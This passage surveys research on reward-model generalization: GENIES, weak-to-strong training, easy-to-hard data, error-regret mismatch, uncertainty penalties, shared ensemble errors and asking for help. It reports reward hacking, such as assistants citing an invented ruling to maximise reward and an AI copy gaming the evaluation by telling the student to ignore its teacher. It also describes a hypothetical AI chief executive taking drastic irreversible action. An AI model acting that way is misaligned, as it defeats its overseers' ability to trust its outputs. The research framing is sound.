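*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, by Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), was one of the broadest early tests. They built 69 distribution shifts, each pairing a set of training cases with a different set of test cases. Their reward models were based on LLaMA, a family of open language models, and the main one had 30 billion parameters. Given an instruction and two responses, each reward model predicted which response followed the instruction better. The standard training method was LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added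 weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

The shifts fall into eight categories. In six of them, the test cases are very different from the training cases. They may require a different skill, be harder, contain better responses, use another language or format, set the task in another context, or look unlike ordinary internet text. The other two categories test for particular mistakes, such as favouring human-like behaviour or relying on a misleading cue.

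In one experiment, the researchers trained the model on Python programming problems and tested it on US history. It picked the better response 84 per cent of the time. Results like this suggest the model had learned a general idea of following instructions.

Another shift was from training on general instructions and exam questions to testing on instructions that mention a reward for disobeying. A simplified example asks for an animal that barks, forbids capital letters, and adds that a reply in capitals would earn $100. The reward models often preferred the disobedient reply. They also favoured accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones, and reproduced common human misconceptions.

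To find out what the reward models had learned, Clymer and colleagues compared them with a rule that needs no training and always picks the response that is more predictable to the original language model. The 30-billion-parameter reward model agreed with this rule on 70 per cent of test examples, but picked the response that followed the instruction on only 66 per cent.

This also explains why the history result is misleading. A good answer about US history is usually the more predictable one too, so a model can do well whether it favors good answers or predictable ones. The good answer and the predictable answer differ when an instruction asks for something people rarely write.

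It is less clear why the models learned this. If they had picked up predictability as a useful shortcut, they should have relied on it more when it worked better in training, but the correlation between the two was only 0.2. Clymer and colleagues suggest that models more easily learn features that are common in the text they were first trained on, though they describe their evidence for this as weak.

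They then collected 15 of the most difficult shifts into the GENIES benchmark and compared seven training methods. Mass Mean Shift performed best. It averages the model's internal activity separately for good and bad responses, then uses the difference between the two averages to score new responses.

| Method | Gain on unfamiliar cases over no training (possible: 48%) | Accuracy when trained on the same kind of case |
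|---|---|---|
| Mass Mean Shift | 12% | 86% |
| LoRA | 4% | 94% |
| Prompt-tuning, which trains only an added prompt | −1% | 84% |

LoRA was the most accurate when training and test cases matched, but gained only a third as much as Mass Mean Shift when they didn't. A developer who compared the two methods only on familiar cases would have chosen LoRA, the worse one for unfamiliar cases. But Mass Mean Shift did no better or only slightly better than chance on six of the 15 shifts, so reading the model's internal activity only partly solved the problem.

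Larger models did better on the six categories of very different cases, but on average did no better on the two that tested for particular mistakes. Their errors also overlapped more with those of the predictability rule. Bigger models may therefore look more reliable on a general test without getting better at telling obedience from familiar-sounding text. Results for the 13-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.95 with those for the 30-billion-parameter model, so developers can do some of this testing on a smaller model, using less compute.

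These models are old, but newer ones have shown a similar weakness. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. One method used easy statements about which of two numbers is larger to train a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, then applied the classifier to harder tasks. Other methods used no labels.

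Researchers added irrelevant cues to pairs of solutions to maths problems. When the prompt included a character who agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. For most methods, extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Nearly all the methods sorted political statements by political leaning, even when prompted to identify the true ones.

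The classifier trained on easy statements did well at separating safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. With the 70-billion-parameter model, it ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one 87 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the smaller model. Training on easy cases can therefore work, but none of the methods was reliable on all the tests, and combining them only partly helped.

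### Weak teachers and strong students

Other studies deal with wrong labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small language model in place of the unreliable human. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new cases, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They then measured how far the larger model closed the gap between the small model's accuracy and the accuracy it could itself reach with correct labels.

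The models belonged to OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest.

| Task | Gap closed by ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the weakest teachers, over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Training a series of models of increasing size |
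| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Further training on text without labels |

Students nearly always did better than their teachers, which is surprising because ordinary training rewards them for copying the teacher. On the language tasks, when the weakest teacher trained the strongest student, rewarding confidence raised the median share of the performance gap closed from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent.

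The last row matters most here because it is the only one about reward models, and it has the weakest results. The labels treated as correct for that task were themselves people's preferences, so closing the whole gap would have produced a model that agreed with people even where they were mistaken.

The students copied some of their teachers' errors. When the teacher was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as training continued. Stopping at the best point would have closed another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks, but finding that point requires the correct answers. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them.

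Later work has closed much more of the gap, at least in small models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment with a teacher model of half a billion parameters and a student model of 4 billion. Two researchers spent a week improving earlier methods and closed 23 per cent of the gap on a set of chat tasks. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and closed 97 per cent.

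On two tasks they had not worked on, their best method closed 94 per cent of the gap in maths and 47 per cent in coding. Their second-best closed 75 per cent in maths but made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger production model, it found no statistically significant improvement. This was a single trial with a simple scoring method, so it doesn't show that the approach fails in large models.

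The copies could also submit each idea to a server that reported how much of the gap it had closed. Their search therefore relied on correct answers, which a developer wouldn't have for the questions that matter. One copy noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it told the student to ignore the teacher, and the researchers disqualified that entry.

Other recent methods try to avoid the teacher's worst labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) trains a classifier to predict which questions the student can already answer, and uses the student's own answers for those. It reports better results than competing methods on three benchmarks. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses several teachers. The student starts with cases on which all the teachers agree, then learns how much weight to give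 each teacher. It usually gave the most weight to the best teacher, even though that teacher was not identified in advance. However, starting from agreement would be risky if the teachers were laypeople who shared a mistake.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Developers could also avoid unreliable labels by training only on questions people can answer. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested this on science, maths and general-knowledge questions. They measured difficulty in several ways, including school grade, experts' ratings and the number of reasoning steps.

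Easy examples usually improved performance on hard questions 70 to 100 per cent as much as hard examples did. The main model tested, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, often needed only about ten easy examples in its prompt. The benefit shrank when the examples were far easier than the questions. On university science questions, examples from the eighth grade (ages 13 to 14) gave 74 per cent of the possible improvement, and those from the third grade (ages 8 to 9) gave 57 per cent.

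Training on easy questions can work better than training on hard ones when the hard ones are difficult to label. In one test, the researchers assumed that people mislabel hard questions twice as often as easy ones. Once 10 per cent of the easy labels and 20 per cent of the hard ones were wrong, training on the easy questions gave better results on hard questions. This favours asking the nurse about wounds, which she labels well, over collecting poor labels on tax, provided training on wound questions also helps the model answer tax questions.

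Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a less hopeful conclusion. They measured difficulty by how thousands of language models had done on each question, using a formula that looks much like Bradley–Terry:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The researchers sorted the questions in six datasets into ten difficulty levels, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the other nine.

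Training mostly helped on questions of similar difficulty. On one dataset, models trained on the easiest tenth of questions did well on other easy questions but quickly got worse from the sixth difficulty level up. When the training and test questions differed greatly in difficulty, some models did worse than they had before training. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either.

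The two studies measure difficulty differently. Kordi and colleagues found that people's measures of difficulty were only weakly related to what language models got wrong, so questions that people call hard may include many that a model finds easy. Hase and colleagues' measure is more relevant to a developer with unreliable labellers, who needs to know what happens when questions get harder for people, because that determines which labels to trust. Kordi and colleagues' result is a reason for caution when questions are hard for the model as well.

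The training also differed. Kordi and colleagues retrained every parameter of models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. These models had already learned to follow instructions, so they may have had less to gain. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on small problems and tested them on larger ones. Every method improved performance on the larger problems except plain supervised fine-tuning, the method Kordi and colleagues used, and reinforcement learning did best. The models had more trouble with changes in how a procedure was presented than with larger problems.

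*The Generalization Spectrum*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, measures how far the benefit of a single example extends. Each programming problem has variants that are steadily less similar to the original, from the same solution in another programming language, to the same solution hidden in a different story, to a different problem of the same type. Reinforcement learning was again better than supervised fine-tuning at turning a memorised example into success on close variants. But some techniques that improved results on close variants worsened them on distant ones. A developer who checked a correction only on similar wound questions could therefore choose a technique that makes answers about tax worse.

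### Why the results seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what was wrong with the training labels, if anything.

| Study | Training labels | Difference between training and test |
|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Correct, with random errors added in one test | Harder for people |
| Kordi and colleagues | Correct | Easier or harder for language models |
| Clymer and colleagues | Mostly correct, but several rules fit them | Another subject or format, or a case where the rules disagree |
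| Burns and colleagues | Often wrong, in ways that depend on the question | None, except that the test labels are correct |

Suppose the nurse labels 1,000 tax comparisons and gets 700 right. If her 300 errors are scattered at random, no simple rule reproduces them. A model that already knows tax law will fit her labels best by following the law, and can become much more accurate than she is. Now suppose all 300 errors favour answers that rely on the abolished relief. The rule "follow last year's law" matches all 1,000 labels, while "follow the current law" matches only 700. Training will push the model towards last year's law, and it will be right 70 per cent of the time, as she is.

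Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, ordinary training would make the student copy the teacher perfectly and close none of the gap. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches a related result in a theoretical model, where training on biased labels doesn't converge on the right answer. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes confidently wrong labels as especially damaging under distribution shift, when they can disrupt the student's learning entirely.

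Clymer and colleagues' results show that correct labels aren't enough either. In their training data, the response that followed the instruction was usually also the one that sounded like ordinary text, so the labels didn't establish which rule the model should learn. With ordinary training, the model learns one of them, a problem concept extrapolation is meant to solve.

The model's existing knowledge also matters. Burns and colleagues and Hase and colleagues both think their training mostly brought out knowledge the model already had. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses differences in knowledge to explain how a student with 60 per cent accuracy could learn from a teacher with 70 per cent and reach 75. If the student is right about some questions the teacher gets wrong, their combined knowledge can give higher accuracy than either had alone. A student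 that makes the same mistakes as its teacher has much less to add.

This makes it hard to apply Burns and colleagues' results to people. A small model's errors may have been hard for their large models to copy because those errors follow no pattern that is common in text. Human errors are common in the writing that language models learn from. Burns and colleagues warn that models may avoid copying their supervisor more easily in these experiments than in future ones with people. Clymer and colleagues found human misconceptions in their reward models even after training on mostly correct labels, which is a reason to take that warning seriously.

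### How a small error leads to bad behaviour

These studies mostly report average accuracy. That isn't enough to judge a reward model used to train an assistant, because training reinforces whatever answers score highest. If the reward model badly overrates one rare kind of answer, its average accuracy hardly changes, but the assistant may learn to give that kind of answer all the time.

Suppose the reward model's training data contains 10,000 tax answers. The model correctly scores 9,990 ordinary answers, each worth 1. The other ten cite an invented court ruling and are worth 0, but the model gives each of them 1.5. Its average error is 10 × 1.5 / 10,000, or 0.0015, which makes the model look very accurate.

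An assistant trained to get the highest possible score will cite an invented ruling every time, and the true value of its answers will drop from almost 1 to 0. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model can prevent this if its strength, λ, is high enough. Here the odds of an invented ruling grow by a factor of exp(0.5/λ) at the optimum, because the scores differ by 0.5. If the starting model cites an invented ruling once in 1,000 answers, the results are:

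| Strength of penalty, λ | Answers citing an invented ruling | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.99 |

A strong penalty also limits how much the assistant can improve, and the developer can't see the last column when choosing λ.

In a LessWrong summary of an ICML conference paper, Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025) call this problem error-regret mismatch. Regret is the value lost by not behaving in the best possible way, scaled from 0 for the best behaviour to 1 for the worst. They call a training dataset safe if every reward model with low enough average error on it leads to low-regret behaviour.

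If the data includes every possible answer, some level of error is always low enough. But that level depends on the rarest answer. When there is only one question to answer, as in the tax example, their guarantee requires:

average error < (share of the rarest answer) × (acceptable regret) / √2

If the rarest kind of answer makes up 0.001 of the data and the developer accepts a regret of 0.1, the reward model's error must be below about 0.00007. The error in the example is about twenty times larger. Language models can produce so many different answers that the rarest would make up far less than 0.001 of the data, and the required error would be too small to reach in practice.

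Choosing the data more carefully may not help either. Suppose the developer accepts an average error of 0.01, and there are 100 completely different ways to give a harmful answer, such as in other languages or odd styles. Their shares of the data can't add up to more than 1, so at least one has a share of 0.01 or less. A reward model could overrate that one and still meet the target. Fluri and colleagues use this argument to show that in some settings no set of training data is safe. Their example of a rare style is a harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space. They also prove that a penalty for drifting doesn't remove the problem in general.

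These worst-case results show that a harmful reward model could pass the check on average error, but not how likely training is to produce one. Fluri and colleagues expect real systems to do better than the worst case, and leave open how much of the trouble seen in practice comes from this cause.

A good score on the accountant's 500 tax comparisons wouldn't be enough for the nurse's developer. If one in 1,000 answers contains an invented ruling, a random sample of 500 comparisons (1,000 answers) would include no invented rulings about 37 per cent of the time. Testing the answers the assistant produces after training would be more useful, because any answer it has learned to overuse will be common among them.

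### When nobody knows the answer

All these tests require somebody to know the right answers. Hase and colleagues say that their results may not apply to questions such as unsolved scientific problems, where almost no amount of human effort would produce reliable labels. Developers most need to know how a reward model behaves on those questions.

Clymer and colleagues compare their tests to wind tunnels, where engineers can test aircraft parts more safely than in flight. A developer can similarly test whether training carries over from school maths to university maths before relying on it for problems nobody can check. However, engineers have a physical theory that relates wind tunnel results to flight, and nobody has a comparable theory of how reward models generalise.

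A model can also pass these tests in a way that won't work on the real problem. People could answer all the test questions, so a model could succeed by predicting what a knowledgeable person would say. Burns and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own experiments, since their models had already read a great deal of expert writing. A model would have no such writing to draw on for a question that no expert can answer.

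A developer therefore learns more when a correction fails a test than when it passes. If a correction doesn't carry over from questions about wounds to ordinary tax questions, the developer has little reason to trust it on harder ones. Passing shows only that it works on tax questions an accountant can mark.

The model's confidence isn't a dependable substitute for labelled answers. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, and checked whether their methods produced lower confidence on the opinions. Some methods did well on the maths, but none produced much higher confidence on it than on the opinions. The researchers warn that such failures can stay hidden until they cause serious harm, since nobody has the labels that would reveal them.

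An accountant can mark a reward model's test on home-office expenses, but she may have to guess the answers about tax relief that became law last month. A reward model that made the same guesses would then get full marks, even if they were wrong.

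## What should a system do where no one's judgement can be trusted?

An assistant asked about last month's tax relief has no good judge to rely on. It could still ask someone, wait, answer cautiously or decline, but it first has to detect that its feedback doesn't cover the question.

### Measuring what the reward model doesn't know

A developer can train several reward models on the same comparisons, each from a different random starting point, and see how far their scores differ. The models tend to agree on answers like those in the data and are less likely to agree on others. If five models score an answer 1.9, 2, 2, 2 and 2.1, the standard deviation is about 0.07. If they score it 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the average is still 2 but the standard deviation is about 1.6, so the average deserves much less trust.

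Some of the spread comes from chance in training. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models in the same way on the same data. The models gave widely different scores to a correct answer about who created Superman, a fairly well-known fact.

A single model can also give a range instead of one score. One method describes each answer by a list of features, z, and works out the uncertainty of its score, u, from the comparisons in the training data:

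u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = cI + the sum of (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ over all the comparisons

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected answers, I is the identity matrix and c is a constant. Suppose there are two features, "checks for danger" and "claims a relief", and c is 1. In each of 100 wound comparisons, the two answers differ by 1 on checking for danger and do not differ on claiming a relief. An answer that only checks for danger then has an uncertainty of √(1/101), or about 0.1, while one that only claims a relief has an uncertainty of 1.

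*RewardUQ* (2026) compares this method with three others. One trains several small scoring networks, and another trains several lightly adapted copies of a language model. The third runs a single model 20 times with random parts switched off and measures how much the score changes. The researchers trained all four on public preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons with known labels.

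The linear method above scored highest in most settings but fell behind on one of the three training datasets. The choice of starting language model mattered more than the choice of method, and methods that only add a scoring layer did much better with a model that had already learned to score answers. Calibration error, the average gap between the probability a model gives and how often it is right, was mostly below 0.10. A model that gave many predictions a probability of 70 per cent and got 62 per cent of them right would have a gap of 0.08. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

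These are respectable results, but they come from questions somebody could answer, since RewardBench has labels. *RewardUQ* also doesn't test whether better uncertainty estimates lead to a better assistant.

### Penalising uncertain rewards

Banerjee and colleagues tested multiplying the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model by the variance of the reward. Making an answer ten times as likely normally adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the penalty. It adds about 4.6 when the variance is 2, and about 0.23 when the variance is 0.1. The assistant can therefore move freely towards answers whose scores are reliable, but needs a much higher reward to move towards answers whose scores are uncertain.

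They trained 80 assistants with the new penalty and 80 without it for each combination of language model and reward. In one combination the reward was the average score of the ten reward models. In the others, a large language model gave each answer a range of scores, wider if people would probably disagree about it. These are four of the seven results:

| Assistant | Source of the reward | Share worse than the starting model, ordinary penalty | Share worse, penalty scaled by variance |
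|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ten reward models | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% | 41% |

The average reward didn't change significantly in any of the seven. The new penalty made bad outcomes rarer but didn't make the typical assistant better. That is still useful if a bad outcome does serious harm.

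However, no person judged these assistants. For GPT-2, the "true" reward was the score from a larger reward model. For the others, it was the midpoint of the range that the same language model had given during training. The theory behind the method also assumes that each score is right on average and that errors on different answers are independent. Neither assumption would be true if the reward models had all learned from people who didn't know that the legislature had abolished a relief.

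Caution in training can backfire. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) challenges what developers generally assume, that a model trained to stay closer to its starting point will behave more safely when it later learns from new experience. It reports that this assumption fails for reasoning models when they exploit errors in the reward on cases outside the training data.

### Mistakes that every model shares

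The formula for H doesn't depend on which answer the nurse preferred, because swapping z⁺ and z⁻ leaves each term unchanged. If she makes 100 tax comparisons in which one answer claims the abolished relief and the other doesn't, the uncertainty about claiming a relief falls from 1 to 0.1, even if she gets every comparison wrong.

Using several models doesn't solve this. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each model's error into a part that all the models share and a part of its own. If J is the number of models and the parts are independent, then:

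expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) × variance of each model's own error

variance of the error in the average score = variance of the shared error + (variance of each model's own error)/J

The shared error doesn't appear in the first formula, and adding models doesn't reduce it in the second. Here are two invented groups of four models:

| | Variance of shared error | Variance of own error | Disagreement | Variance of error in the average |
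|---|---|---|---|---|
| All trained on the same mistaken labels | 1 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.01 |
| Each makes different mistakes | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

A developer who trusted the group with less disagreement would choose the one whose average is much less accurate.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal an error that all the models share. Suppose every model gives a tax answer a score of 3. The answer may be worth 3, or it may be worth 0 and every model may have scored it 3 too high. The scores are the same either way, so the developer needs evidence from outside the group of models to tell which is true.

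That evidence can be hard to get. When Afrin and Shihab used two other reward models as outside judges, the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions. Outside judges would therefore help the developer least on questions without an answer key.

Groups of models are still useful. On maths problems, choosing the best of 32 answers by the average score of five models gave slightly better answers than using one model, and the scores exaggerated the answers' quality less. But in another test, four models were only as useful as about 1.5 independent ones because their errors were correlated. If adding more models left that correlation unchanged, even an unlimited number would be only as useful as about 1.8 independent ones.

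Disagreement can therefore flag the deckhand's dressing but will probably miss the errors about home-office expenses. To catch those errors, a developer has to record who gave the feedback and how much they knew about the subject.

### Asking, waiting or declining

Once the assistant notices that it is uncertain, what it should do depends on who knows more than it does. As with corrections, it should ask the nurse about her own aims and an accountant about the law, and it can use the earlier methods for choosing among human teachers. Waiting helps only if more evidence is coming, for instance if the tax authority will publish guidance in three months.

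Suppose correct tax advice is worth £100 to the nurse and wrong advice costs her £200. The assistant has a 60 per cent chance of being right, and an accountant charges £40.

| Response | Chance of being right | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant answers | 60% | −£20 |
| It asks the accountant about a settled rule | 90% | £30 |
| It asks the accountant about last month's relief | 65% | −£45 |
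| It declines to answer | – | £0 |

The assistant should consult the accountant about the settled rule but decline to advise on the new relief, provided that staying silent does no harm. If the nurse has a deadline tomorrow and would pay a £100 penalty for missing it, declining is worth −£100, and the assistant's own guess is the least bad option.

The calculation also assumes that the assistant can estimate its chance of being right accurately. If it learned from people who hadn't heard that the relief was abolished, it might put that chance at 95 per cent. Answering would then seem to be worth £85, so it would answer without asking anyone.

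Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that developers can't prepare a system for every situation, since the world keeps changing, and that nobody can supervise every action of every system. His research programme therefore aims for systems that recognise unfamiliar situations, ask for help and do something safe until help arrives.

Recognising unfamiliar situations has proved difficult even in a simple game. Plaut and his collaborators used CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent learns to run right instead of collecting the coin. When their agent asked for help, a mentor that knew the real goal took over for the rest of the level. The agent did no better when it asked whenever several trained models disagreed than when it asked at random at the start of a level. It did better when it asked whenever it gave a low probability to its most likely action.

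Having the agent ask for help with a fixed probability at every step also worked, because an agent still playing after a long time has probably missed the coin. But this works only because running to the wrong place does no harm in this game. If it did immediate damage, help would come too late. Plaut suspects that the standard methods failed because moving one small coin is a much subtler change than they usually have to detect.

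A system can also stop when there is nobody to ask. In another experiment, Plaut and his collaborators gave 12 language models 144 simulated tasks that involved using tools. Another language model scored the results for safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3. Telling the models they could quit raised safety by 0.17 on average. Telling them to quit if they couldn't rule out harm or didn't know enough to judge the risk raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

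That is a large gain for a few added sentences, but it might have come from reminding the models about safety rather than from letting them quit, because the study didn't test the two separately. The models also had to recognise the risk themselves, so the prompt wouldn't help with a danger they had learned to regard as normal.

### What the formal results guarantee

Most learning algorithms with a mathematical guarantee learn by trying everything, which is unacceptable if some mistakes are permanent. Plaut illustrates this with a choice between two actions, one leading to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of 0. An agent that knows nothing else can't tell which is which until it has chosen, and then it can't go back.

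In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), the agent can ask a mentor what to do. It can also apply what it has learned to similar situations, though less reliably as they become less similar. It mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm and asks the mentor when its situation is too different from any it has seen.

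The 2025 paper proves that the number of questions the agent asks and the total reward it loses compared with the mentor can both grow more slowly than the number of steps. The agent would then gradually stop needing help, and would do almost as well as the mentor on average. For example, if the number of questions grew as the square root of the number of steps, the agent would ask 10 times in its first 100 steps but only 1,000 times in its first million.

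But the theorem guarantees only that the assistant will do almost as well as its mentor, even if its mentor on tax is the nurse. The agent must also be able to measure exactly how similar two situations are, which Plaut calls unrealistic. Similarity can also mislead. In tax law, two questions about inherited houses can have opposite answers when the only difference is that one owner died the day before the abolition took effect and the other the day after.

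A later theorem covers the case with no mentor. At each step the agent either acts, using what it learned in training, or abstains and gets a reward of 0. Acting is worthwhile in a fully familiar situation but may be disastrous in a strange one. The theorem assumes that the reward can change only gradually as situations become less familiar. If acting is worth 1 in a familiar situation and can lose at most 0.5 for each unit of distance from it, acting can't do harm within a distance of 2. At a distance of 3 the worst possible result is −0.5, which may be worth risking to find out what acting does there. The agent can therefore explore outwards a little at a time and abstain wherever the possible loss is too large.

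The agent learns from this only because it sees the reward after it acts. If an assistant advised the nurse to claim last month's relief, it might see her tax bill fall at once but not learn of the error until an audit years later. Sometimes nobody can say even afterwards whether the result was good, because people have never decided what they want in such a case.

### When there is no answer to find

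Stuart Armstrong illustrates this with an AI chief executive, trained on examples of good and bad business decisions to raise its company's share price. The AI switches the company to making semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, as assistants and companions, and gives prototypes to the shareholders. The public is appalled, the government bans further production, and the company closes. The shares are now worthless, but the shareholders own the only such bears. The bears are good listeners, run their owners' social media well and bring them status, all of which the AI had planned.

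The plan raises two kinds of question. One is whether the shareholders value the bears more than the money they lost. They never told the AI how much money they would give up for status and companionship, because nobody thought the question would arise. But they did have a preference and can make the comparison, so asking them would probably help.

The other question is whether it was right to make the bears at all. Most people have no view on semi-sentient toys made from human tissue, and would have to form one by comparing the bears with something they know, such as pets, servants or medical uses of tissue. Armstrong says he could end up for or against the plan, and that a person's conclusion may depend on which comparison comes to mind first. He describes such values as "under- (but not un-)defined", because people have relevant values but these don't settle the case.

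If he is right, a survey would create an answer rather than discover an existing one. Suppose a developer describes the bears to 200 people, comparing them with pets for half the group and with servants for the other half. If 70 per cent of the first half approve and 30 per cent of the second, the overall approval of 50 per cent results from dividing the group evenly. If about 60 per cent approve in both halves, the survey is more likely to have found a real opinion. Learning that the bears suffer would still settle the matter for many people, so a developer should look for missing evidence before deciding that a preference is underdefined.

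Real institutions face the same difficulty. When southern states began to leave the United States in 1860, it was unclear under the Constitution whether a president could stop them. James Buchanan concluded that secession was illegal but that the federal government had no power to prevent it. Abraham Lincoln claimed war powers to stop it. Both could cite existing law, and reading it more closely wouldn't have settled the question, because its writers hadn't chosen an answer.

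An AI system's decisions can have stakes that are just as high. If people could escape death by copying their minds into computers, they would have to decide what they would give up for it. They might lose a year of memories, or their personalities might change subtly. A system that acted on one reasonable view of this trade-off could do something irreversible that many people would have rejected after more thought.

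Armstrong thinks that a very capable system can't avoid such decisions, because even a good policy has strange side effects that it must either accept or give something up to prevent. He wants it to learn to extend values as people do. He argues that people seldom reach absurd conclusions in unfamiliar cases, though he admits that they are more likely than machines to reach actively evil ones. A more modest approach is to learn how people want such cases handled. The shareholders may have no view on the bears but firmly believe that their company shouldn't make new kinds of sentient creature without public debate. That preference may be well defined even when their preference about the bears isn't.

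### Situations that people's values can't handle

Wei Dai worries that an AI system may itself create the unfamiliar situation, even if it is trying to help. He suspects that people's values make sense only within a small range of situations with unclear boundaries, and that their reactions outside it are close to random. A system that speeds up technology more than it speeds up moral thinking could take people out of that range, then treat their reactions as instructions.

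Asking them first may not prevent this. To ask about a choice nobody has faced, the system has to explain it, and some explanations are persuasive but wrong. Even a careful system may be unable to identify which ones will distort the person's judgement. According to Dai, a very cautious system may be unable to decide anything or may settle for many poor options that merely look safe, while a less cautious one may corrupt the values it is trying to serve.

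One objection is that a person's values can't be wrong about themselves, so there is no separate standard they could fail to meet. Dai replies that a random reaction to a bizarre case doesn't deserve to count as someone's real values. This reply is easiest to accept when the reaction changes with the wording. If a person's view of a new situation is stable and survives argument, it is harder to justify having the system ignore it.

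Others are more confident in human reasoning, which has worked far outside the conditions in which people evolved. People can also notice that a case is strange and slow down. Dai agrees that careful reasoning might reach good conclusions given enough time and discussion, but he expects frequent mistakes before then and thinks perhaps only a few people would reach those conclusions.

A system could learn values from people in safe and familiar surroundings, and ignore contradictory judgements from people under strange pressures. But people who have been through something may know more about it than those who haven't. The writer Christopher Hitchens thought waterboarding was an acceptable way to interrogate people, but he quickly changed his mind when he voluntarily underwent it. Dai answers that people could choose new experiences once they were ready for them. That would preserve the chance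 to learn, but someone would have to judge when they were ready.

### Declining to go there

Charlie Steiner suggests that a trustworthy system should look at the strangest situations and then avoid them. He wouldn't trust his own evaluations there, especially if the situations were selected because his evaluations of them were unusual.

A system that searches for the plan people would rate highest makes that kind of selection. Suppose it considers 1,000 familiar plans and ten strange ones, all equally good. It predicts people's approval of the familiar plans with a typical error of 0.1, and of the strange ones with a typical error of 2. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best-looking familiar plan will seem about 0.3 better than it is, and the best-looking strange plan about 3 better. The system will choose a strange plan more than 99 per cent of the time, although strange plans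 make up about 1 per cent of the options. In this example, it could exclude them all without missing a better plan.

A system that avoids unfamiliar plans could miss a cure for a disease. Developers want AI systems partly for new inventions, and an invention that led to nothing unfamiliar would have little value. One commenter on Steiner's essays noted that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past. The nurse can't avoid the tax relief introduced last month by relying on last year's law, because she still has to file her return under the new rules.

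Avoidance also works only when the system recognises what to avoid. If its reward models share a mistake, it may treat a strange plan as an ordinary one, and the proof about shared errors means that examining their scores more closely won't help. A person checking the plan may also miss the problem if the plan's effects are outside what she knows. Declining the cases that the system does recognise will prevent some harm, but it can't be the only protection.

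Where some novelty is unavoidable, the system can at least favour steps that people could later reverse. It might suggest that the nurse file an ordinary return now and amend it if the guidance turns out to allow the relief. She would go without the money for a few months. The same rule would count heavily against giving everyone a harmless drug that kept them permanently content, even if they all approved in advance, because afterwards probably nobody would check whether it was what they had wanted.
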